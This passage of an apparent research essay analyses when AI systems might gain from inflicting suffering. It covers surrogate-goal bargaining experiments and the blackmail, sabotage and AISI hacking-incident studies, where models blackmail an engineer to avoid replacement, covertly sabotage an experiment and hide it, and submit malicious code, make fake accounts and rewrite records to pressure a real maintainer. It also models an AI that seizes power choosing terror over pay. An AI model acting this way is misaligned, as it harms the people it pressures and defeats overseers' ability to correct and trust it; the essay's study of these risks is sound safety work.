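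A related method, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation, keeps the original strategies and changes only what happens when they clash. Each agent submits a program that makes its usual demand but switches to a less harmful outcome if the demands are incompatible and the other side's program proposes the same switch. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% while the other demands 80%. If they renegotiate, both still try to take over, but neither triggers the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used. That would still be terrible for bystanders, though probably much better than the alternative.

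### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues report what seems to be the first experiment on this idea. They tried to give language models the goal of preventing a threatener from burning its own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. The surrogate goal works as intended if the model gives in to both threats equally often.

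The researchers compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
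- **The three-step procedure with extra training** also fine-tunes the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the intended behaviour, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and both did far better than simple prompting. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and simple prompting changed them by more than 10% when the models couldn't reason in writing first.

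The models are old, however, and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers did their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might adopt a surrogate goal from a simple prompt, or they might have different problems, so the ranking of methods may not hold for them.

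The experiment also tested only the target. No threatener had to choose between the two kinds of threat, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would switch to the harmless one. If a model responds to both exactly the same way, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. A developer could give the threatener a reason by making the model slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but that would change its behaviour towards a threatener who had never heard of surrogate goals.

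An incidental finding was that, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to threats that would harm nobody they were supposed to protect as readily as they gave in to real ones. The researchers had to tell them not to. This is worrying because such an agent would be easy to extort, with or without a surrogate goal.

### What remains unsolved

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is largely about why agents might not use safe Pareto improvements even though everyone would benefit. They may prefer different improvements or doubt that the other side will take part. The work on renegotiation shows that, under certain conditions, agents would choose the same improvement, and each would do at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. But the result relies on assumptions, including some about the agents' beliefs, that may not hold for real AI systems.

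Safer conflict may also encourage agents to demand more, much as insurance can make people less careful. If refusal leads only to a platinum sphere, Alice risks less by making a large demand. Bob may foresee this and refuse to take part. The agenda considers two conditions that might reassure him. Alice could make the same demands whether or not Bob takes part in the arrangement or, more strictly, whether or not she expected him to. Nobody has settled which condition an opponent would require. If it is the stricter one, developers may have to install surrogate goals before their systems make any other bargaining commitments.

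Developers could also rule out these solutions by accident. Suppose a company, as a precaution, forbids its AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. This seems reasonable, but a badly written exception could let a misaligned system change its goals in other ways.

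The agenda also warns that training models to avoid such mistakes could make them delay commitments that would have helped. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, AI systems that are better at cooperating may also be better at colluding against humans.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports some early tests of whether models would make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, but adds that very limited capacity is holding back progress.

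### Digital minds as hostages

If digital minds could suffer, they would be much easier than people to use as hostages. A system might steal a copy of a mind that its opponent values, or create new minds just to threaten them. Either would take only data and computing power, so *c* could be very low.

A stolen copy differs from a kidnapped person in that the owner may still have the original. Giving in also doesn't guarantee an end to the threat, because the threatener can delete one copy and secretly keep another. An opponent who expects this has little reason to give in, just as a prisoner who expects the pain to continue has little reason to talk. The threat would be more effective if the threatener could prove that it had deleted every copy, but it's hard to see how anyone could prove that.

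Threatening to make newly created minds suffer works only against an opponent that cares about strangers. A company that wants to protect its customers might ignore such a threat, while a government that wants to prevent suffering everywhere might not. Caring about more beings therefore gives a threatener more possible hostages, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI systems safer by making them more compassionate.

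The threat works only if the opponent believes that programs can be sentient, that these particular programs are, and that the threatener would make them suffer. There is no accepted test for whether a program is sentient. A detailed copy of a human brain would probably convince more people than a chatbot that writes distressed messages.

Whether the threat works depends on whether the opponent believes that the minds can suffer, even if that belief is wrong. An opponent that wrongly believes they can suffer may give up something valuable to protect programs that feel nothing. If the opponent is sure that they can't suffer, the threatener has no reason to threaten them, even if they can. The danger arises when the opponent correctly believes that the minds can suffer but still refuses the demand, because the threatener may then carry out the threat.

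An opponent who is unsure whether the threatened minds are sentient may still take the threat seriously if it covers enough of them. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the minds are sentient might treat a threat to a million of them like a threat to 100,000 people. But the threatener can easily exaggerate the number, so a careful opponent would ask whether the threatener has enough computing power to run a million minds, and would take the threat less seriously the more implausible the number was.

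Surrogate goals might help here too. An AI system could respond to a threat to run some harmless program exactly as it would to a threat to run minds that suffer. If both programs used the same computing power, the threatener would lose nothing by switching to the harmless one. The designers would still have to choose a program that certainly feels nothing, which is difficult if it resembles a mind. Clifton and colleagues use the example of simulating clouds, which would avoid this difficulty, since hardly anyone thinks a simulated cloud can suffer.

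## How today's AI systems behave when coercion would pay

Since 2025, researchers have tested what AI systems do when pressuring a person would help the systems reach a goal. Most of these tests use staged scenarios and fictional victims, but AI agents have also put pressure on real people. In nearly all the cases, they used threats, public attacks or deception. Such coercion can succeed without causing much suffering, as when a blackmail victim pays at once, so evidence that a system coerces people doesn't prove that it would hurt them.

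### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the staff's emails. The emails showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

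The threat could work only if the engineer feared exposure, so the models did stand to gain from that fear. In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. When the executive planned to replace them and his aims conflicted with their goal, most of the models took actions that led to his death. But his death would have removed the obstacle whether or not he suffered. So although the killing is worse than the blackmail, it is weaker evidence of whether a model would use suffering as a means.

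The usual objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer other options. In terms of the condition for when inflicting suffering benefits an agent, the experimenters had made the best painless alternative almost worthless. The high rates suggest that the models preferred blackmail to being replaced, but they don't show what the models would have done if appealing to the engineer's manager had a fair chance of working.

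Later versions of the test record a model's behavior in more detail. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) separates blackmail from other coercion, compliance, refusal and complaints through legitimate channels. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes six strategies, from acceptance and professional appeals to veiled threats and explicit blackmail, and rates the model's resistance from 0 to 10. Both count a threat as blackmail whether or not the model would carry it out. A high blackmail rate therefore doesn't show that the model would expose the affair after its target refused to comply, when exposure could no longer save the model.

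### Calculation or storytelling

Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". In a later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of conversations and didn't cover situations in which the model acts on its own with software tools. They think that in such a situation the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. It then behaved as an AI in such a story might, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly.

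Some of their results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of documents that combined such stories with texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

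Reading stories doesn't change how well blackmail works, so a model that only calculated its chances should have gone on blackmailing. But the stories may have changed what the model values, as well as how it expects an AI character to behave. A model can also both calculate and follow a story, since it still has to work out whom to threaten when it plays a blackmailer. A system that calculates will use threats when they serve its goals, but one that follows a story may use them even when they don't, if the story seems to require it.

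Kutasov and colleagues also found that a low blackmail rate can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data instead showed the model advising users about their own ethical dilemmas, which reduced the rate to about 1% with a small fraction of the text.

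### Sabotage by models of 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and looks for other kinds of misconduct in models from six developers. In one staged scenario, an AI agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts where it can post.

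Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it quietly changed the experiment so that it would have no effect. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the work in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

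Gemini had a way to stop the experiment without hurting anyone, and used it. This is consistent with an agent that uses painless means when it has them, but the scenario wasn't designed to compare sabotage with pressuring the project lead.

Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they designed the scenarios to find failures and adjusted them against particular models. The samples are small too, so a model that does something in none of 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%.

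### Pressure on real people

Lynch and colleagues describe an incident outside the laboratory involving matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues interpret as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

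This is closer to inflicting harm for gain than the blackmail tests are, because the agent actually attacked a real target. But the motive is less clear than in a blackmail note. The maintainer couldn't avoid the attack by giving in, since it was already public, so it put pressure on him only if he expected the agent to take it down or publish more. It might also have warned other maintainers not to reject the agent's code. Or it might have been retaliation with no further aim, which would be closer to spite. An offer to withdraw the article if the maintainer accepted the code would have been much better evidence of an instrumental reason.

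The other case began in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, tested several models with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

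In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the incident caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) called it serious. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

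AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. It also hadn't told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve the challenge within its limits. But AISI notes that the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions needed for the intended solution. The lack of a legitimate route therefore can't fully explain the behavior, although the intended solution may still have been difficult.

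Mythos 5 used the maintainer as a means to its goal, which was to get the maintainer's approval. That goal didn't require the maintainer to feel any distress.

### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue from there in a simulation without internet access.

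The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs that included all 16 of them. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

So Mythos 5 usually obeyed a prohibition but ignored evidence that a real person would be harmed. In the condition for when inflicting suffering benefits an agent, harm to the maintainer seems to have added nothing to the disadvantages. That looks like indifference, but the model also made excuses, which an indifferent agent would hardly need.

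When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and it used all of them to argue that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that a responsible designer would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. Similarly, the interrogators in d'Ambruoso's account called their methods something milder than torture. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such excuses, which could make harm harder to detect.

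The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, which the researchers couldn't avoid. If Mythos 5 suspected this, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it believed to be real. Still, the original attack had a real target, and the model had called that person simulated too.

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges.

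| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
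| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack if attacking became easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, which is more reassuring if the reasoning is sincere.

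Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models have better values or behaved differently because they recognised the test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain. In 89% of runs it stated that the responses from its software tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

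### Varying the price of the painless option

These results show that some AI systems will threaten, deceive or attack people to achieve another goal. They can't show that a system would choose suffering over a painless alternative, because none of the tests offered both options and specified the resources each would take. A better experiment would keep the goal fixed and vary only the resources the painless option takes.

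Suppose an AI agent in a simulated company needs a supplier to release a shipment by Friday. It has a budget of 100, and its score is whatever it has left at the end. It can spend 5 to frighten the supplier into releasing the shipment, or pay a fee of *q*. Both methods always work. The researchers vary only *q* between runs.

Since both methods bring the same gain, only their costs matter. Let *s* be the amount the agent would give up to spare the supplier. It frightens him when

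*q > 5 + s.*

| Attitude to the supplier's suffering | *s* | Choice as the fee rises from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it no weight | 0 | Pays up to 5, then frightens him |
| Has limited scruples | 30 | Pays up to 35, then frightens him |
| Has very strong scruples | 95 or more | Pays at every price |
| Wants him to suffer | −20 | Frightens him even when the fee is zero |

The supplier gives in only because he is afraid, so an agent that frightens him is using his fear as a means. The fee at which the agent switches from paying to frightening him shows how much it would pay to avoid using his fear. A real model's choices would be less consistent, so researchers would look for the fee at which it starts to frighten him more often than it pays.

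A model that follows a story should behave differently. It might frighten the supplier in 60% of runs whatever the fee, but change its behaviour when the researchers rewrite the scene and keep the prices the same.

Some runs should also let the supplier refuse after a threat. To rule out reputation as a motive for carrying out the threat, the researchers could tell the model that it will never deal with him again and that nobody else will find out. If it still carries out the threat, it may be acting out of spite or following through on an earlier commitment.

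The experiment has to measure what the model does rather than what it says it would do, because Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between the two. The model should also be free to negotiate, ask a manager for help or accept a late shipment, so that it isn't forced into a choice as in the blackmail tests. Researchers would need hundreds of runs at each price, because even if the model made no threats in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

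The hardest problem is that the supplier has to be fictional, and the model may realise this. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well, or it might frighten the supplier because it thinks he isn't real. How its behaviour changes as the fee rises is therefore more informative than how often it frightens him overall. Suspicion could raise or lower the number of threats at every fee, but it wouldn't obviously make them more common as the fee rises, so a model that shows this pattern is probably weighing the threat against the payment, whatever it believes about the supplier.

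## Applying the tests to six AI scenarios

Nobody can run that experiment on an AI system that governs a country, so we have to estimate the terms of the condition. The six questions about need, alternatives, verification, commitment, cost and observers help structure that estimate. The table applies them to six scenarios, which range from police tools to AI systems far more powerful than today's.

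| Scenario | What does the agent need? | Painless alternative | Can it verify results? | Can it commit to stopping? | Cost of infliction | Who could penalise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A state uses AI to interrogate detainees | True answers, or confessions | Searching records, payment | Often | Poorly, since officials can change their minds | Moderate | Courts and journalists, where they are free |
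| 2. An AI police system earns its score from closed cases | Confessions that a court accepts | Proper investigation | It doesn't need to | Fairly well, since a signature closes the case | Almost none, unless the score includes one | Judges, defence lawyers, auditors |
| 3. One AI holds secure control and has no rivals | Almost nothing from people | Blocking what people do | Yes | It has no need to | Almost none | Nobody |
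| 4. An AI has seized power but still needs people | Work, and no sabotage | Pay | It sees output but not effort | Only if people trust it | Resistance | The people it needs |
| 5. Two AI powers bargain, and at least one cares about sentient beings | A concession | Trade | Yes | Perhaps, if they can inspect each other | Low, apart from retaliation | The other power |
| 6. An AI runs many digital workers that may be sentient | Work | Redesigning the workers | Mostly | Yes, but the workers may not believe it | Almost none | Owners and regulators, if they think the workers can feel |

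The entries describe a typical version of each scenario, and a change of detail can alter them.

### Interrogation and police work

Suppose a government detains forty people after a bombing. An AI system questions them, checks their answers against phone and bank records, and tells officials who seems to be hiding something. The officials have a reason to hurt a detainee because he may then reveal something true, so his suffering would be a means of getting information. The system strengthens this reason when it can check an answer it couldn't have found itself, and weakens it when it finds the answer in the records first.

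The system does little to make the government's commitments credible as long as officials control it. They can order it to continue after a detainee has told everything, or to give up on him early. He knows this, so the ceiling on credible torture still applies. To remove it, the government would have to build an interrogator that ignores government orders once an interrogation has begun, and few security ministries would want one.

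If records or payment reliably produce the same answers for less, the government no longer has this reason to torture. But it may never have wanted information. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) lists repression and punishment by governments, alongside surveillance, among the ways people could misuse AI. A government that wants to frighten the detainees' neighbours can gain from torture even if every answer is useless. If officials never check the answers, for example by sending someone to an address a detainee gave, they probably aren't torturing for information.

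Suppose a police AI system drafts questions for suspects and advises officers how long to hold them, and its score depends on how many cases are closed. A confession that a court accepts will raise the score whether or not it is true. If frightened suspects sign confessions more often, training will favour advice that frightens them, and their fear would be a means to getting the signature. This is probably the closest of the six scenarios to what AI systems already do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so.

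Changing what the score counts would remove the system's reason to use pressure, while a penalty would do so only if it were large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each closed case earns one point, pressure closes 90% of cases, and honest investigation closes 30%. If auditors detect pressure in 10% of the cases where the system uses it, pressure earns more than investigation unless the penalty for each detection exceeds six points. If the system learns to hide the pressure and the detection rate falls to 2%, the penalty has to exceed thirty points.

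Even a large enough penalty might only lead the system to fabricate evidence, as Mexican police seem to have done after the country's reform. Innocent people would still go to prison and suffer there. That suffering would be a side effect, because the system could close the cases just as well if the prisoners didn't suffer.

### An AI in secure control

An AI system with secure control and no rivals has little reason to deter people, because it can stop them from acting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, arguing that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. In this comparison, the AI is indifferent to people. They might starve if it covered their farmland with solar panels, but it would gain nothing from their hunger.

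However, such a system would lose almost nothing by inflicting suffering, so a very small gain could be reason enough to do it. The gain might come from research. If a simulation of sentient beings were less accurate without suffering, the suffering would be a means. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a future civilisation might also leave the suffering in to save effort. The suffering would then be a side effect, and would end if an equally easy simulation without feelings were available.

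The six questions can't detect an agent that wants suffering for its own sake. An AI system could become such an agent through what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in making it care about suffering but an error reverses the goal. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead.

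The motive could also come from a person the system obeys. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% said that humans should build a hell for the wicked if there isn't one already. The same respondents also said that the unbearable pain of evil people should never end and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and many of these people would presumably hesitate if they had the power. But motives matter much more than incentives for an AI system in secure control, or for a person who controls one, because so little else would restrain them.

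### An AI that still needs people

Suppose an AI system has seized power but still needs people to run the power stations, mines and chip factories. It can pay them or terrorise them. If it chooses terror, their suffering is a means of making them work.

Full cooperation is worth 100 to the system. Pay secures 90% of it at a cost of 20, for a net value of 70. Terror secures 70%, but the system spends 5 on carrying it out and loses another 15 to resistance, such as sabotage and escapes. That leaves a net value of 50, so the system chooses to pay.

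But if people don't trust the system to keep its promise, many will hide or do as little work as they can. If pay then secures only 60% of their cooperation, its net value falls to 40, which is lower than that of terror.

The next table goes back to the original numbers and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | When terror would beat pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation that pay secures | 90% | Below 70% |
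| Cost of pay | 20 | Above 40 |
| Cooperation that terror secures | 70% | Above 90% |
| Cost of carrying out terror | 5 | Never (at zero, terror nets 55) |
| Cost of resistance | 15 | Never (at zero, terror nets 65) |
| Value of full cooperation | 100 | Never (pay leads by a fifth of the value) |

Here pay and terror have the same total cost, and pay is the better choice because it secures more cooperation. This result depends mainly on how far people trust the promise of pay, what pay costs, and how well terror works. A lower cost alone doesn't make terror the better choice, although low costs mattered a great deal for interrogation and threats.

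Changing one assumption at a time can be misleading, because a single development may change several. Better surveillance might raise the cooperation that terror secures to 85% and also cut the losses from resistance to 5. Either change alone would give terror a net value of 65 or 60, still below that of pay, but both together would raise it to 75, which is higher than that of pay.

Distrust might also weaken both methods. People who doubt that the system will pay them may also doubt that it will spare them if they obey, which gives them less reason to obey. If pay secures 60% and terror secures less, pay is the better choice again.

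People would have good reason to distrust the system. Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans will find it hard to make credible bargains while AI capabilities keep growing, because both sides can expect the terms to change. Workers who see the system building robots to replace them know that it will need them less each year. If the costs stay the same, terror stops being worthwhile once full cooperation is worth less than about 29, and pay does once it is worth less than about 22. Below that, the system would have no use for either, and its position would resemble secure control.

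If people could rely on the system's promise to pay them, it would have no reason to use terror. Terror nets 50 when people distrust the system, whereas pay would net 70 if they trusted the promise. The system should therefore be willing to give up as much as 20 to make its promise credible. For example, it could pay people each morning in advance or leave them in control of something it needs. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would keep the balance of power steadier, but somebody would have to enforce the cap before an AI system seized power.

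### Bargaining between AI powers

Suppose two AI systems each control a large share of the world's resources, and one of them wants to protect a population of sentient beings. The other can threaten to harm those beings in order to win a concession, so their suffering would be a means to that end. If neither system cared about sentient beings, such a threat would achieve nothing, and any suffering would be a side effect of fighting between the two.

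The most dangerous pairing is a system that cares about others and an opponent that doesn't, because concern for others makes a system easier to threaten and less willing to carry out threats of its own. In the earlier example of the threat condition, a threatener that would lose 1 by carrying out its threat broke even if about 1% of targets gave in. If concern for the victims raised that loss to 50, it would need 33% of them to give in.

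The opponent would have no reason to threaten suffering if it knew that the caring system never gave in. If the caring system had a surrogate goal, the opponent would still have a reason to make threats, but would direct them at something harmless. Agreed limits on fighting could also help. Goldstein argues that enemies can agree to limit a war when they have something in common to base the rule on. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so they and humans could find it hard to agree on sparing civilians or on how to treat prisoners. Two AI powers might have more in common and could agree, for example, not to copy each other's digital minds. But if only one of them has sentient beings to protect, the other would gain little from such a rule.

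Trade isn't a real alternative for an agent that rejects compromise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics often can't compromise on their sacred values and may even welcome conflict, and an AI power could be acting for such people. The AI might also have acquired aggressive habits of its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists tendencies researchers could look for in advance, including making large threats, escalating conflicts and recommending large punishments for wrongdoers.

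### Digital workers that may be sentient

An AI system that runs a billion digital workers does so for their output, so any suffering would most likely be a side effect. Their suffering would be a means to that output if the pain itself made them learn better, or if the system had to threaten them to make them work.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems that have subjective experience. Most of those who answered a question about welfare expected the overall welfare of such systems to be neutral or positive ten years after the first one is created, but 20% expected it to be negative. Reasons for pessimism included designers who neglect welfare, monotonous tasks, painful training, and users who don't realise that a system can feel. Few of these require anyone to gain from the suffering. Some experts thought commercial pressure would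 favour happier minds because they might be more productive or stable. The sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important, so the reasons are more useful than the percentages.

People may create such minds without knowing it. The median estimate in the survey was that humans would create only 37% of digital minds intentionally. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that developers who optimise performance could unintentionally trap sentient systems in monotonous or painful tasks.

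A painless design that worked equally well and cost no more would remove the problem, but somebody would have to look for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds can express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their situation. If a worker can complain, its owner has a chance to notice suffering that is a side effect. The same standards might also reduce deliberate coercion, since employers in the labour model punish less when workers have better alternatives. But being able to ask to leave doesn't help a worker much if its employer decides what happens next.

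### How such assessments go wrong

People can easily mistake indifference for cruelty, particularly when it causes large-scale suffering. Slavery involved both indifference and deliberate harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the suffering that slaveholders caused generally unintentional, except for corporal punishment. A slaveholder who housed people badly to save money gained nothing from their misery, but he did gain from their fear of the whip. To prevent the suffering, making the same process painless is enough if the agent is indifferent, but if it relies on fear, someone has to find another way to achieve what the fear did or make fear less useful.

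Another mistake is to ignore painless alternatives. In the example of pay and terror, terror has a net value of 50, so someone who considered only terror would conclude that the system should use it. The opposite mistake is to assume the agent has an alternative that it lacks, such as offering pay when nobody trusts the offer.

Many assessments also assume a single rational actor. Goldstein argues that the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they are playing, so the same analysis can cover one superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents or a corporation of different AI systems. That simplification may be fair for forecasting wars, but it works less well for cruelty, because torturers have often had different interests from the governments they worked for. In the police scenario, the city wants less crime, the company that sold the system wants to renew its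 contract, and the system's training rewards closed cases. An assessor should apply the six questions to each of them separately.

Finally, an agent can have a strong reason to inflict suffering even if it is unlikely to do so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that an AI system seizes power while it still needs people. If it does, there is a 40% chance that they distrust its pay, and then a 50% chance that it acts on the calculation in favour of terror. The overall probability of terror by this route is 1%. If the chance of a seizure of power were 0.05% instead, the overall probability would be 0.01%, but the system's reason would be just as strong. METR was not aware of any agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That is some evidence for a low probability, but only for the agents that exist so far. An agent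 with no instrumental reason may also inflict suffering through malice or habit.

### How published work ranks the scenarios

Nobody seems to have ranked these six scenarios, and people who write about s-risks rarely rank scenarios. Baumann doesn't say whether incidental or agential s-risks are worse, though he considers natural ones less worrying. He warns that a detailed example can seem more representative than it is, and that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. Both warnings could apply to the six scenarios here.

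The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on deliberate harm. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, its earlier experiments focused on suffering that results from conflict, which is closest to the scenario of bargaining between AI powers. It now also studies motives for causing suffering outside conflict, such as sadism, spite and punitiveness. By mid-2026, the center had decided to narrow this work to malevolent personas, the harmful characters that a language model can take on.

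Such characters can appear unexpectedly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a study in which researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, and up to 50% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The page also marks the organisation's 2020 list of priorities as outdated.

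The Center on Long-Term Risk seems to focus on malice because of how bad the outcome could be, and it would prefer a misaligned AI system to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. This focus doesn't mean that it expects deliberate cruelty, and its agenda on personas states that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. Its *Risk factors for s-risks* looks for conditions that could make many scenarios more likely, such as a lack of effort to prevent suffering and technology that gives agents new reasons to create it.

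jonleighton and david-veldran put particular emphasis on AI systems that faithfully follow human values when those values neglect suffering. That would draw more attention to digital workers, whose owners might simply not care, than to an AI system that terrorises people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of risks but doesn't measure suffering directly. It reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. Power centralisation, which is most relevant to the state interrogation and secure control scenarios, was rated among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures, and 11% if they took pragmatic ones. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far below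 the scale of an s-risk. The rating scale also didn't cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures. Their ranking therefore can't show how the digital workers scenario compares with the others.

The ranking of the scenarios depends on the criterion. The AI police system is closest to existing technology. The instrumental reason to inflict suffering is strongest when an AI power threatens an opponent that cares about sentient beings, or when an AI system needs people who won't trust it to pay them. It is weakest under secure control. Digital workers could well be the most numerous victims, but most of their suffering would probably be a side effect. Someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible might therefore start with digital workers, even though instrumental reasons play only a small part in that scenario.

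### Whether to publish such assessments

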